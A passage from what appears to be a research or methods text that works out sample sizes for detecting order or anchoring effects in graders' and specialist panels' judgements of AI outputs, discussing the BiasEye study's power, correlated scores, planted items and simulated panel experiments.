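n ≈ 4 × 7.84 / 0.1² = 3,136

judgements, or 1,568 per group. A difference of 0.1 would mean that the aid removed the whole effect. If it removed half, the two groups would need 12,544 judgements between them.

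BiasEye's study had 18 valid participants and 40 applications, or 720 scores per criterion. Even if all the scores were independent, that would be slightly too few to detect an effect of 0.1. The study was not designed to measure a difference in slopes between its two groups, and the smallest difference it could reliably have detected is 0.21, about twice the size of the whole effect in the interviews.

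Scores from the same people or about the same items are rarely independent. *AMEL* calculates that 8,387 measurements on 63 items contained about as much information as 870 independent ones. Randomizing the order within each grader removes the effect of constant differences in leniency, but graders would still differ in how strongly the order affects them. If that effect has a standard deviation of 0.1 across graders and each grader scores 40 outputs, the study needs about 1.4 times as many judgements, or roughly 4,400 from 110 graders to compare two groups.

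Planted items can cut the number of judgements needed to a quarter, from 784 to about 196 for an effect of 0.1, if the outputs before them are two standard deviations above or below average and the effect grows in proportion to the gap. Only judgements of the planted items count towards this number. Researchers would also do well to start with short answers, because 3,136 GDPval-style comparisons would take more than 3,000 hours of specialists' time.

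Threshold panels make too few decisions to supply such numbers. A panel that made ten a year would need about 78 years to reach 784. Researchers could instead give many specialists the same evidence about an invented model, along with a randomly assigned high or low rating for its predecessor. Detecting a gap of half a standard deviation between the two groups would take about 126 people, slightly fewer than took part in the resubmission trial.
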